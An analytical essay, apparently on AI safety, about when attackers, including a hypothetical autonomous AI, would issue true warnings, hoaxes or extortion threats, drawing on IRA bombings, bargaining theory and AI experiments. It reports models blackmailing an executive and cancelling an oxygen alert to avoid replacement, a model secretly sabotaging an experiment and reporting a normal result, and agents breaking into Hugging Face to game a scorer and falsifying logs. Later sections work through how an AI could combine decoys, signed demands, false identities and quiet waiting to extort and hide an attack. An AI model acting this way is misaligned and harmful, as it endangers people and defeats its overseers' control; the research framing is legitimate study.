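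On Bloody Friday, July 21, 1972, bomb warnings overloaded the police in Belfast, though probably nobody planned the overload. The IRA set off 19 bombs in the city within 80 minutes. It gave warnings for most of them, but hoax calls came in at the same time, and the police could not clear every place. Nine people died and 130 were injured. Brown thinks the hoaxes were at least partly to blame, and discusses them as pranks by outsiders rather than as part of the IRA's plan. Even without the hoaxes, the police might have had too many true warnings to handle, because a bomb exploded about every four minutes.

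Seán Mac Stíofáin, the IRA's chief of staff at the time, later said republicans were convinced the British had deliberately disregarded the warnings. A Special Branch veteran gave Brown a more ordinary explanation: a warning had to pass through several offices before it reached a patrol, so officers standing near a bomb might not yet have heard about it.

An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible would have welcomed that confusion, but it was a disaster for the IRA. Moderate nationalists turned against the group and its American fundraising fell. Ten days later, thousands of soldiers moved into areas of Derry that the IRA had controlled, and the group's leaders judged their position so weak that they told members not to resist.

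## Why would anyone announce a real attack?

A true warning gives the police time to clear the area and perhaps to stop the attack. The IRA usually accepted that risk because it lost support when it killed civilians, as it did on Bloody Friday. An autonomous AI might have no supporters to lose, and it could hide a real attack among decoys without mentioning it. It would then need some other reason to announce the attack.

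### When a warning is worth giving

The earlier examples assumed that attackers always warn. In Brown's model, an attacker who warns does damage of D2 and also gains G, the cost to the government of mobilising. One who stays silent does more damage, D1, but pays a political cost, X, for killing people who might have escaped. If the government responds to warnings but not to silence, the attacker should warn when D2 + G is greater than D1 − X, or

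X > D1 − D2 − G

An attacker should warn only if the backlash against a surprise attack would outweigh the damage it gives up by warning minus the cost of the response. Pranks affect whether the government believes a warning, but as long as it responds, they don't affect whether an attacker should give one.

In Manchester, all three terms favoured a warning. On Saturday, June 15, 1996, between 75,000 and 80,000 people were in the city centre when IRA members parked a truck bomb outside a department store and phoned in its location and roughly when it would explode. The police had about 90 minutes to clear the area. An army team with a bomb disposal robot arrived with half an hour left, but the bomb exploded anyway. It did about £1 billion of damage and killed nobody.

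Without a warning, the bomb could have killed a great many people, and the outrage would have been X. Warning did little to reduce the expected damage to property, because the police could move people but not buildings, but it gave the army a chance to disable the bomb and stop the attack entirely. The IRA also gained G, the cost of emptying a busy city centre on a Saturday. If the army had a 10% chance of disabling the bomb and the evacuation cost £20 million, the IRA would have given up £100 million of expected property damage by warning and gained £20 million of disruption. Warning would then have been the better choice for the IRA if avoiding the outrage was worth more than £80 million to it.

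An attacker who wants to kill loses much more by warning. If the target is one person, who can leave, D2 may be zero. Brown found that the IRA, ETA and Peru's Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement warned only when they were trying to destroy property. In the earlier worked example, a search cost 1 and prevented 10,000 of damage, so the attacker would warn only if X were above 9,999.

An attacker who suffers no political harm from killing people should warn only if G is larger than D1 − D2, that is, if the government would lose more by responding than the response would save. But in that case the government has no reason to respond, unless ignoring a true warning would embarrass it. Such an attacker can therefore rarely gain by telling a sensible government the truth. This result depends on the model's assumption that the attacker gains whatever the government loses. An attacker who valued disruption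 more than the government minded it might still warn.

The condition also changes if the government can't respond at all. The attacker then loses nothing by warning, so even a small X is reason enough to do it. Brown calls such a warning "self-exculpatory", because its only purpose is to shift the blame. An attacker who had already overloaded the responders could therefore announce the real attack and lose almost nothing. The warning might not shift much blame, however, since the public blamed ETA for Hipercor despite its warning.

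### Which groups warn?

To test the role of X, Brown collected data on bombings of civilian targets between 1970 and 2012 by 37 groups that had each carried out at least 100 such attacks. Research assistants spent about six minutes on each attack, mostly searching news reports for a warning, and reached a judgement on 4,670 of the 8,413 attacks. The dissertation's introduction gives the total as more than 3,800 bombings, and its main analyses use 3,223.

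Nobody can observe X directly, so Brown looked for circumstances that should raise or lower it. A group that hides in its supporters' homes has to worry more about offending them than one that controls territory or has a foreign government behind it. Brown used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a warning when the others stay the same.

| Factor | Effect on the odds of a warning | Strength of the evidence |
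|---|---|---|
| Territory or a state sponsor | Lower | Strong; the effect appears in all six main models |
| Aim of taking over or destroying the state | Lower | Moderate; not significant when Europe and the rest of the world are separate |
| Abusive government | Unclear | The effect disappears after allowing for whether an attack was in Europe |
| Religious motive | Unclear | No significant effect |
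| Suicide attack | Lower | Weak |
| Attack in Europe | Much higher | Strong, but hard to interpret |

In the main models, holding territory and having a state sponsor each cut the odds of a warning by more than half. For one kind of group outside Europe, with limited political aims, the predicted chance of a warning fell from about 14% to 4% if it had both. Groups were also more likely to warn before attacking tourists, transport, schools or religious institutions than before attacking government targets.

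Brown's published statistics on how well the models fit imply that groups warned before only about 9% of these bombings overall, with rates of roughly 40% in Europe and about 2% elsewhere. The IRA and ETA are therefore poor guides to what attackers normally do.

The difference between Europe and elsewhere is also the study's main weakness. None of the five European groups held territory or had a state sponsor, so their dependence on local people is hard to separate from anything else they had in common. The best evidence for Brown's explanation is that dependence still predicted warnings when the analysis excluded Europe.

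The data have other limits. If news reports of a bombing didn't mention a warning, the researchers recorded that there had been none, so they probably missed some warnings. Brown also left out unsuccessful attacks, some of which may have failed because a warning helped the police. The study did not count threats to bomb a business unless it paid protection money, or to attack unless the government made a concession, so it is much more informative about true warnings than about extortion.

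### Taking credit afterwards

A group can also announce an attack after it has happened, when it has no surprise left to lose. But Kearns (2021), in *When to Take Credit for Terrorism?*, notes that groups leave the vast majority of attacks unclaimed, so wanting people to know what they did can't be their only consideration. Observers still attribute about half of the unclaimed attacks to a specific group.

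In *Voice and silence* (2010), Hoffman uses competition to explain why groups claim some attacks and not others. When many groups are active, supporters can't tell whom to reward for an attack unless someone claims it. Min lists fear of prosecution, destruction and popular backlash among the reasons to stay silent. According to American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (2014), Kearns, Conlon and Young argue in a 2014 paper on lying about terrorism that avoiding a truthful claim can itself be a strategy.

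Claims serve a different purpose from warnings. A warning can save lives but gives up surprise, while a claim made after an attack does neither. Hoffman's explanation also applies poorly to a lone AI, which would have no rival groups and perhaps no supporters. But staying silent after an attack could hurt an AI that wanted to negotiate. The National Interest's *Why Terrorists Do—and Don't—Take Credit for Attacks* quotes Hoffman as observing that people often take anonymous attacks as a sign that a group is unwilling to compromise.

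An extortionist may do better to claim an attack afterwards than to announce it in advance. The political scientists Kydd and Walter argue that talk alone is not enough to change behaviour when two sides have conflicting interests, and give the hypothetical example of al-Qaeda telling the United States about the September 11 attacks a day early. An attacker who strikes without warning and then claims responsibility keeps the element of surprise and proves that it can carry out its next threat. But nobody will pay to prevent harm that has already happened, and the government may be less willing to bargain after an attack.

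### What an AI would gain by speaking

An AI might not need popular support, but it would probably still need people. The blogger arcaderhetoric points out in *Extinction Attacks* that computers wear out within years and that replacing them takes a global supply chain, from mines to chip factories. An AI that killed everyone before it could run that supply chain itself would not survive long afterwards. If an attack failed, people could also shut the AI down and delete every copy they could find.

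Such an AI would have a high X but would not necessarily give warnings, because its dependence on people is mainly a reason not to attack them at all. In Brown's model, chance decides whether there is an attack, so the model cannot show this. Dependence would lead to a true warning only if the AI gained from the damage or disruption and lost from the deaths, as the IRA did in Manchester.

Extortion gives an AI a more direct reason to speak, because nobody can meet a demand they haven't heard. Suppose that a surprise attack is worth D1 to the AI, an attack after a threat is worth D2, and a concession is worth V. If the victim gives in with probability q, and the AI attacks only if refused, threatening is better than striking by surprise when

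qV + (1 − q)D2 > D1

For simplicity, this leaves out X and G. Here is how likely the victim must be to give in for three different AIs:

| What the AI mostly wants | Surprise attack (D1) | Attack after a threat (D2) | Concession (V) | Chance of a concession needed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concession | 10 | 5 | 300 | About 2% |
| The concession, but the attack is also valuable | 100 | 50 | 300 | 20% |
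| The attack | 100 | 50 | 90 | No chance is high enough |

An AI that wanted mass deaths would be in the last row. An evacuation would prevent the deaths it wanted, and no concession would make up for that. It could try to collect the concession and then attack anyway. A threat would then be worthwhile if the chance of the victim conceding were above 56%, but a victim who suspected this plan would have no reason to concede.

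Announcements can also frighten people into changing their behaviour without any negotiation. Brown notes that the Taliban often gave general warnings before bombing polling stations, perhaps because the warnings themselves kept voters away. An AI that wanted people to abandon a place or stop some activity could have a similar reason to announce attacks, though it would have to carry out enough of them to be believed.

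### Bargaining and surprise

There is a general argument that an AI should prefer bargaining to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two sides dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole amount. War is worth $30 on average to each side, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. As long as both sides lose something by fighting and can divide what they want, there should be a deal that both prefer to war. Fearon makes an exception for those who enjoy fighting for its own sake, which would also cover an AI whose goal was the harm itself.

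Surprise can make such a deal impossible to keep. Suppose that whoever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning. Attacking first is now worth $55, so each side needs at least that much to stay peaceful, and $100 is not enough for both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other to keep a truce without a sheriff to enforce it.

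A side with a real capability may also lose it by revealing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Russia might have offered better terms if its leaders had judged Japan's strength more accurately. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan would have made it less likely to work. An AI with one prepared attack would face the same problem, because proving that the threat was real would also help responders.

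Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, and concludes that bargaining is especially likely to fail. People find AI capabilities hard to measure, and they have no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always obey, and so see no need to bargain.

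Even if the two sides agreed about their relative strength, an AI that was becoming more powerful could not easily commit to keeping a deal once it was stronger. People would have a reason to act while they were still ahead. Some deals would make this worse. An AI that accepted an off-switch would lose much of its power to resist later demands, and people would lose some of their own power to resist if they let the AI improve itself.

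An AI that is gaining power has a strong reason to say nothing. A threat made today would reveal its hostility while people could still stop it, whereas a threat made later might come from a much stronger position. arcaderhetoric considers two ways for an AI to wait quietly, by pursuing its goals in secret or by earning people's trust and gradually taking over. Either way, it could still attack later.

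The same post also argues that if a large attack is likely to fail, an AI might do best to admit that its goals differ from ours and offer to negotiate. Goldstein likewise thinks trade could make peace more valuable to both sides, and suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights. An AI that could trade for what it wants would have less need to threaten anyone.

It is hard to say which of these considerations would matter most. The theory was built to explain wars between states, which know who their opponents are and usually where to find them. A hidden AI that could threaten only one attack would have much less to bargain with. An AI far stronger than humanity would not need to bargain, and Goldstein's analysis leaves that case out. Extortion backed by a real attack seems most plausible from an AI that could do serious harm but couldn't simply take what it wanted.

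### When decoys help a silent attacker

An attacker who wants no concession and doesn't mind blame could still send decoys. But decoys alert responders as well as distracting them. A guard who would normally ignore an unfamiliar van may report it on a day full of bomb threats. So decoys help only if they lower the overall chance that someone discovers the real attack.

Suppose a real attack has a 5% chance of being discovered if there are no hoaxes. A wave of hoaxes makes everyone more alert, which would raise the chance to 40% if responders had time to follow up everything they noticed. If their workload cuts that 40% to a tenth, the chance is 4%, slightly better for the attacker than no hoaxes. If it cuts the 40% only to a quarter, the chance is 10%, and the hoaxes have doubled the risk of discovery.

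The break-even point is an eighth, since an eighth of 40% is 5%. If discovery depends on how many alert responders are free, the hoaxes must occupy more than seven in eight of them. A government could therefore make decoys useless in this example by keeping a quarter of its responders out of the search. Much of the extra alertness would also come from the public, whom hoaxes don't occupy in the same way. But someone has to take the public's reports, and hoaxes can tie up emergency lines, as they may have done in Rome.

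Even when the decoys work, they only raise the attacker's chance of going undiscovered from 95% to 96%. If sending them carried much more than a 1% risk of someone tracing the attacker before the attack, it would do better to stay quiet. Decoys are more useful to an attacker who is likely to be caught without them. If the chance of discovery started at 30%, and alertness raised it to 60% before overload cut it to a quarter of that, it would end up at 15%. Guards already watch prisons closely, which may be why the IRA considered using bomb threats as cover for a prison break.

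These figures assume that hoaxes make responders more alert. After enough floods of false threats, responders might become less alert than they were at the start, and decoys would then help an attacker even if responders weren't overloaded. But the Italian hoaxes showed that officials can learn to ignore a type of message while still watching for suspicious objects.

None of this requires the attacker to mention the real attack. Suppose it has prepared one attack and can threaten 199 other places. Search teams can check 20 of the threatened places in time and will find the attack if they check the right one. Other responders still have the 4% chance of discovery from the case where the hoaxes work well.

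| What the attacker announces | Chance that responders discover the real attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Only the 199 false attacks | 4% |
| The 199 false attacks and the real one | About 14% |

Putting the real attack on the list gives the search teams a 10% chance of finding it, on top of the 4% chance that someone else notices it. This more than triples the risk of discovery, so an attacker that only wanted concealment would leave it off. To include it, an attacker would need to expect a concession or less blame in return.

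The exception is a set of threats that covers nearly every possible target. Responders who suspected a decoy could then concentrate on the few places that had received no threat, so leaving out the real target would draw attention to it. With 200 threats among many thousands of possible targets, responders would learn almost nothing from an omission.

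## How do AI systems behave when they can threaten or deceive?

Incentives help explain when a threat would be worth making, but AI models don't always follow them. The most direct evidence on whether models would make threats comes from experiments Anthropic published in June 2025, in which models blackmailed a fictional executive to stop him from replacing them.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

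*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers told each model that it was a company's email agent and gave it access to the company's fictional emails. From these, the model could learn that Kyle, an executive, planned to wipe and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the models to threaten him, but five models from five companies tried to blackmail him in 79% to 96% of runs, with Claude Opus 4 at 96%. When the researchers removed the threat of replacement, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

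The researchers had left the models few options other than blackmail. In some versions, the emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, and Salib expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The models may also have realised that they were being tested, and they blackmailed less often when they suspected this, so Salib argues that they might behave worse in real use. The rates are a poor forecast of how often a working email agent would blackmail someone, but they are good evidence that a model can resort to extortion without being told to when its other options seem closed.

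This was also an unusually easy kind of extortion. Kyle knew the affair was real, and the model had the evidence and an email account, so it could clearly expose him. The warning didn't give Kyle a way to prevent the harm, whereas a bomb warning might help the police stop the attack. For the threat to work, Kyle had to believe it, and the model had no attack to hide. It was less certain that the model would follow through, because exposing Kyle after the wipe had begun would not bring the model back. The experiment measured how often models made the threat, not whether they would have carried it out or whether a real executive would have given in.

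In a more extreme test, Kyle was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. On average, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time. Kyle's death would by itself prevent the replacement, so the model had no need to bargain or to tell anyone what it was doing. The two tests offered different choices, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the argument that an AI has a reason to speak when it wants a concession and much less reason when the harm alone would achieve its goal.

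### Newer models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's models behaved this way. It concludes that their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which didn't prepare them to act as agents with tools. In an unfamiliar situation, Claude seems to have treated its instructions as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in fiction might. In a related test, it behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude. The early blackmail rates may therefore reflect imitation of science fiction as much as self-preservation, but an agent imitating fiction can still do harm if it has a real email account.

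Training a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which it behaved well lowered its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its values cut the rate to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a person about an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post about the same research, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test.

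A perfect score on one test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic didn't train its later models on those scenarios, so their scores are more informative, although their training data may have included descriptions of the test. The scores also cover only Anthropic's models.

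*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for new failures in models from six companies. None of the four kinds it describes is blackmail, but one involves concealment. In that scenario, a model had to run an experiment on another AI after objecting to the experiment on welfare grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job, its colleagues would notice and restart it. It made the experiment useless instead, reported a normal result, and confessed only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The ten other models never did so in 200 runs, though all ten sometimes interfered openly.

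These rates are rough. The researchers were searching for failures, and 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test. Still, its reasoning about the cancelled job is a clear example of an AI staying silent because an announcement would let people undo what it had done.

Outside the laboratory, an AI agent has also tried to coerce someone. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. The attack put pressure on him but was not an extortion threat, because the agent harmed him without threatening to do so first.

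### Simulated nuclear crises

Blackmail tests usually end with one message, so they don't show how a model manages its reputation. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and separately chose its real one, which could be different. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, but each could remember whether the other's earlier announcements had matched its actions.

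They matched about 70% of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 managed 72% to 75%, and Gemini 50%. Claude's honesty varied a great deal with how aggressive its action was:

| Level of Claude's action | Did what it announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it once they rose. That may be right, but the table exaggerates the pattern because it seems to group turns by the action Claude took. Even a model whose actions differed from its announcements at random would tend to go further than it had announced on its most aggressive turns. In the passage that Payne quotes as an admission of the strategy, Claude attributes its escalation to its desperate military position and doesn't mention its earlier honesty.

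GPT-5.2 came closer to using empty threats as cover. In one game against Gemini, it had often announced more than it did. It announced a serious escalation on turn 18 but acted mildly, then announced a large nuclear campaign on turn 19 and launched it. Gemini had noticed the gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions, and expected a conventional attack. The earlier empty threats had made a real strike harder to foresee. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned this or simply changed its behaviour as the deadline approached.

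In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. All-out war followed, but GPT-5.2 had apparently chosen only a final warning, and the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Gemini may therefore have judged its opponent's intentions fairly well. An accident also turned the campaign in the first game into all-out war.

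Threats rarely made the models back down. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model made even a minimal concession in any game. An extortionist would struggle against such opponents, however well it managed its credibility. But the models were playing assigned characters, including a leader described to them as unpredictable, and several scenarios made backing down look damaging. A company facing a ransom demand might behave differently. All three models are also several versions old.

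### Promises and bluffs in games

Simpler games make it easier to tell a planned lie from a change of mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. It also rated how much it trusted the others. The researchers counted a broken promise as premeditated if the model had already written in its plan that it would announce one thing and do another.

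No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In groups where every member was the same model, the rate of broken promises ranged from 0% to 98.6% depending on the model and the game. Where models lied most, their written plans usually included the lie, although the researchers note that a written plan may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

A false announcement can be a broken assurance or an empty threat, and these have opposite effects. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each does better by ordering an expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 usually promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. Llama 4 Maverick announced that it would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. Both broke their word at least 96% of the time, so a measure of lying alone would rate them equally harmful. But the Llama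 group earned about 50% more because its members cooperated.

The games offer little evidence of models building trust in order to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly the reverse in the diners' game. It broke every promise in the first round and only 6% in the second, and its trust in the other players rose as they all became more honest. GPT-5.2 grew less honest in a game where one player has to volunteer to accept a loss for everyone's benefit. Its rate of broken promises rose from 10% to more than 30% in the first few rounds, but fewer than one in 20 of the broken promises could be predicted from its private plans. A model can therefore take advantage of other players' goodwill without having planned to.

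Poker is a closer match for a sender with conflicting needs. A player who is bluffing wants opponents to believe the bet, while a player with a strong hand wants them to doubt it, so a good player makes the two bets look alike. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested older OpenAI models at Liar's Poker, a bidding game built around bluffing, and found that they generally assumed nobody was bluffing. Newer models may have overcome this weakness, since *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Opus played poker at an expert level when given a library of poker strategy.

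### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The independent evaluator METR investigated at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

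Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and learning about it was the main motive for roughly 60. Others mostly wanted solutions to their tasks.

METR describes no threat or demand, and no agent announced the attack. None tried to alert a human, and only a handful considered it. When one agent suggested writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulative. The agents wanted information they could take without anyone's consent, so a threat would have gained them little and might have led Hugging Face to lock them out sooner.

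The agents tried to conceal what they were doing, but mainly from software. They believed the scorer would read the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained some falsified entries, all apparently small tests. OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to defeat. They often reasoned about getting past automated security, but rarely about deceiving people.

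Two details matter for how a group of AI agents might handle threats. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures within days, without anyone asking them to, and sent 429 signed messages among themselves. At least one agent, however, acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The agents also made rules for pausing or vetoing each other's plans, but some agents ignored those rules, which supports the earlier worry that a deal with one copy of an AI might not bind the others.

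The investigators delegated most of their review of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that made mistakes, so they may have missed rare behaviour. They also didn't investigate whether the attacking agents would have done something worse under other conditions. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can keep up an unauthorised attack for days, which the blackmail tests could not show, but it is not evidence that they would use this ability for extortion.

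### When people supply the aim

Criminals who use AI for extortion have already decided to extort someone. Anthropic's misuse report, for example, describes thieves who published a technology provider's data to press for a ransom. They chose the target themselves, however much of the work they left to AI agents. A caller who uses a synthetic voice for a bomb threat also chooses the target. The AI makes the crime easier but has no use for the money.

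Such cases are good evidence of what AI can do for an extortionist, but not of what it would do unprompted. The blackmail tests are better evidence of inclination than of ability, because the models chose extortion themselves but didn't have to steal the compromising material, which the researchers had left in the mailbox. An autonomous AI would need both inclination and ability, and neither kind of evidence covers the two together.

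### Testing both aims at once

No published experiment seems to have rewarded a model both for winning a concession and for hiding a real attack. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) covers the first aim but gave the model no attack to hide. It told a model in a resource-sharing game to take a fixed amount each month, threaten to use up everything if the others objected, make its threats believable, and follow through on them. In Payne's games, a leader could benefit from both credible threats and surprise, but the same opponent was both victim and responder.

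A test of both aims would need separate victims and responders. An abstract game would be enough, where the targets are squares on a board and harm is measured in points, so nobody would have to write a realistic threat. Victims would decide whether to concede, and responders would decide which squares to check. After every message, each player would estimate the probability that the threat was real. Researchers could then compare those estimates with the true base rate to see whether the sender had made one group believe the threats and the other disbelieve them.

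The sender should also be free to say nothing. If the rules forced it to make threats, its messages would show little about whether an AI would choose to announce an attack. A private plan, as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, would help show whether any deception was deliberate. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) used another check, scoring the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale, from no mention of the promise to awareness that others couldn't observe the lie.

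The most informative comparison would be between senders with different rewards. These invented figures show how the results might look:

| What the sender gains from | Victims who concede | Real attacks that responders find |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions only | 40% | 70% |
| Concealment only | 10% | 20% |
| Both, if the aims are compatible | 38% | 22% |
| Both, if the aims conflict | 25% | 45% |

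The averages alone would not show whether a sender achieved both concessions and concealment in the same game. A sender that pursued only concessions in half of its games and only concealment in the other half would also produce the last row, so the researchers would have to check individual games. They could also compare the sender's total score with the best score an honest sender could get. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) defines a similar measure, the "deception bonus", as the extra payoff available from deceptive play.

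The researchers could tell disbelief from overload by varying how many squares the responders can check. If responders could check every square without harming their other work but still left some unchecked, overload could not be the reason. If they missed attacks only when they had too few checks, while still rating the threats as likely to be real, the sender would have hidden its attack without making anyone doubt the threats.

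## Could one autonomous AI pursue both aims?

No experiment has rewarded a model for both aims, so for now the best we can do is reason about how a single sender might keep them apart. It could sign its demands but not its hoaxes, use different names for the two, or make its demands in private and send its hoaxes in public. It could also send the hoaxes first, then attack, and make its demands afterwards.

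### Signing the demands

A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed that exact message. Outsiders who learn a code word can reuse it, but a signature copied onto a different message fails the check. An AI could sign a message proving that it can do harm, sign its demands with the same key, and leave its decoys unsigned. Victims would then know which demands came from whoever sent the proof, however many hoaxes were circulating.

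An AI could also make its promises more believable by letting victims read its program. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that software could be much easier for others to inspect and could make more complex conditional commitments (promises that depend on what the other side does). That could lead to deals that benefit both sides. But an extortionist that let a victim read its program might also reveal where and how it meant to attack.

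The victim can pass a signed demand to the responders, who can check the signature just as easily. If only the real threat is signed, they know where to search. To keep them busy, the AI has to sign empty threats too, and then victims can no longer use the signature to tell which threat to believe. A signature proves who made a threat but not that the threat is real. The IRA's code word had the same limit, since it came with 37 hoaxes in 61 calls.

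In the earlier worked example, victims stopped paying once there were more than 10 threats, but 20 teams could check up to 20, so no number of signed threats would serve both aims. If the demand were 200 instead of 1,000, the concession threshold would fall from 10% to 2%. The AI could then sign 40 threats, each with a credibility of 2.5%, and victims would pay while the teams could reach only half of the sites. In general, some number of threats will work if L/R, the loss that paying would avert divided by the demand, is larger than the number of sites that responders can check.

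So the two aims can be compatible, but this isn't a very attractive plan. The responders would still have a 50% chance of finding the attack, compared with 5% in the earlier example of an attacker who announced nothing.

Signing also links all the messages to the same key. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) model a patient player who meets a series of short-term opponents and, before each round, announces what it will do. The player builds a reputation for doing what it announces, whatever that is. An anonymous extortionist can build such a reputation under its key, so each signed threat that proved empty would make its next demand less credible.

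### Separate names

An AI could protect its reputation by making its demands under one name and its hoaxes under other, invented names. New names are easy to create, and an AI could plausibly write in the styles of many different people. The AI would never have lied under the name it used for extortion, so its hoaxes under other names would not damage that name's record.

Using separate names for hoaxes and extortion works only while nobody connects them. If each wave of hoaxes gives investigators a 10% chance of finding the link, there is a 65% chance that they will have found it after ten waves. Every past hoax would then count at once against the name used for extortion.

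The hoaxes also make the extortion demands less credible while the link between the two is still secret. A victim who has never heard of the name behind a demand has to judge it by what threats are usually like, and most threats would now be false. Italian officials learned to discount a type of message without knowing who was sending it, and they would also have disbelieved a genuine demand that resembled the hoaxes.

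The AI could overcome this by building a record under the name it uses for extortion, but that means carrying out attacks. Responders would then check threats from that name first, so hoaxes under other names would provide little cover for an attack announced under it. The hoaxes could still help hide a different, unannounced attack, but the AI would then be running two separate operations, and the hoaxes would make the extortion harder.

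### A private demand and public noise

The victim and the responders don't have to see the same messages. An AI could send a company a private demand with convincing proof and send the police a flood of threats with none. The company might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or because it feared retaliation. The police would then judge the threats they received without knowing about the private demand, and might dismiss them.

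Spies sometimes manage something similar. *Le Bureau des Légendes* models a double agent whom two rival intelligence agencies have each forced into service. The arrangement survives only within a "corridor" of beliefs in which both agencies want to continue. Such a corridor can exist in the model, but the arrangement must eventually collapse, partly because the agencies keep learning and the risk of exposure adds up. That might not matter to an AI that needed the arrangement for only a few days. But rival agencies hide information from each other, whereas a victim and the police usually cooperate, so an extortionist's corridor is probably much narrower.

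If the AI made private demands of ten victims and each had a 20% chance of telling the police, there would be an 89% chance that at least one did. That victim would hand over the private proof, which responders need to pick out the real threat. Secrecy is more plausible with a single victim who has a strong reason to hide the matter. Even then, a company is more likely to keep quiet about stolen files than about a bomb that could kill its staff.

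### Hoaxes first, demands later

If the AI pursued the two aims one after the other, nobody would have to believe and dismiss its threats at the same time. It would first make decoy threats until people learned to ignore them, then attack when they weren't expecting it. After the attack, people would know that the AI was dangerous and would take its later demands seriously.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how people come to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show that a person is reliable, so the person benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract, but in some situations the person benefits from choosing to "cash in" on the reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how reputation affects the use of intelligence sources, note that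 in models of this kind people typically build trust before they exploit it.

A sender of decoys could do much the same in reverse. It would build a reputation for being harmless by making only empty threats, then exploit that reputation with a real attack, probably only once.

The sender would therefore have to choose its moment carefully. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, considers resources such as double agents and cracked codes, which a government usually risks revealing when it uses them. In the main model, the best policy is to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold. Axelrod illustrates this with a game in which a player pays to keep rolling a die and chooses when to stop. Taking the first roll, whatever it is, earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher earns $8.25, but waiting for a six loses $3. (These figures match a game in which each roll costs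 $3.50 and the final roll pays $3 per spot.)

An AI that waited would have to send more waves of hoaxes, each of which might help investigators trace it. It would also have to delay its extortion while it taught people not to believe threats. An AI that expected its developer to find it soon would have reason to settle for a less valuable opportunity.

Axelrod also warns that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. An opponent who is saving a deception for an important occasion may behave predictably until then. So a police force that has correctly dismissed hundreds of small threats can't assume it would recognise a much larger one.

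### Egypt's mobilisations in 1973

The surprise attack on Israel in October 1973 came after a sequence of this kind. Egypt had held large military exercises every spring and autumn since 1968. In April 1973 a highly placed Egyptian source told Israel that war would begin in mid-May. Israel's military intelligence service thought this very unlikely, but the army called up some reserves and moved a few units forward. No attack came. Accounts differ on whether Egypt had seriously intended to attack in May and postponed the attack at Syria's request.

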